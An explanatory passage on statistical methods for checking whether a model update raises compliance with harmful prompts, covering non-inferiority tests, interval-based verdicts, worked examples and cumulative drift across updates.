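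Non-inferiority can be easy to establish for a model that always refuses. If the new version refuses 300 times in a row, its compliance rate is probably below 1%. The increase in compliance cannot be larger than the new rate, so it is probably below 1 percentage point too, whatever the old rate was.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) shows the risk of releasing any model that is not significantly worse. In one calculation, the true loss is 0.20, four times the acceptable loss of 0.05, and the standard error is 0.10. A developer who only checks for significant harm would release this update about 56% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% of the time for one who uses a non-inferiority test.

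They also simulated updates that had to be safe on 32 groups of examples, with one group getting slightly worse than the limit allowed. Checking for significant harm let the update through in 99.7% of trials, compared with 2.6% for the non-inferiority test. The harm check's error rate was up from 92.7% with a single group because the Bonferroni correction made harm harder to detect.

The non-inferiority test needs no such correction when every group has to pass. If a developer requires ten dangerous prompts to pass at the 5% level, a model that is too harmful on one of them can be released only if that prompt passes by mistake, which happens at most 5% of the time. This guarantee holds only if the developer chooses the checkpoint before the test. When Zhang and colleagues tested 100 harmful candidates on the same data without a correction, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials.

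If the new version fails, Zhang and colleagues keep the old one. They had to do this every time in their experiments with a public dataset of digits, because they had too little data to establish safety. A developer who adopts such a rule without collecting enough draws may never be able to release an update.

### Four possible verdicts

The interval and the threshold together lead to one of four verdicts on a harmful prompt. The examples assume a threshold of 5 points.

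| Verdict | 95% interval for the rise in compliance | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Important change | Entirely above the threshold | 6 to 14 points |
| Real but small change | Entirely between zero and the threshold | 1 to 4 points |
| No important change | Includes zero, with its upper end below the threshold | −2 to 3 points |
| Undecided | Includes the threshold | −4 to 36 points |

An interval entirely below zero means that compliance has fallen, and the tester can compare it with the threshold for improvements.

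Suppose the old version complies in 15 of 300 draws and the new one in 39 of 300. The rate has risen from 5% to 13%, and the 95% interval for the rise is about 3.5 to 12.5 points. If the threshold is 3 points, the verdict is an important change, because the whole interval lies above it. If the threshold is 5 points, the verdict is undecided, because the rate has almost certainly risen but the true rise could be above or below 5 points.

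More draws could settle the question. If the true rates are 5% and 13%, about 1,400 draws per version would give an 80% chance of an interval entirely above 5 points. While the result is undecided, the sensible default for a dangerous prompt is to keep the old version.

The developer has to choose between 3 and 5 points before seeing the data, because the choice changes the verdict. If nobody set a threshold in advance, the tester can report the smallest rise that the data rule out, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does for a different measure. In this example, a one-sided test at the 5% level rules out rises of more than about 11.8 points, a figure readers can compare with their own thresholds. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cautions that such a limit is not a finding of equivalence, and treats results as inconclusive when the limit is larger than a difference that would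 matter.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* contains real examples of the other verdicts, using 90% intervals and a margin of 2 points. It compared models running normally with the same models inside scaffolds, software that organizes their work. One scaffold, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and using tools. Its overall effect was statistically significant but smaller than 2 points, so the effect was real but small. On a test of social bias, ReAct changed the result by 0.2 points, and the interval included zero and stayed within the margin, so there was no important change. A scaffold that used several agents changed the result on the same test by 7.6 points, with an interval of 6.5 to 8.6, which is an important change.

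Small changes can also add up over successive updates. If each of ten updates raises compliance by 0.9 points, each change is below a 1-point threshold, but together they raise compliance by 9 points. A developer should therefore compare each new version with a fixed earlier version as well as with the previous one.
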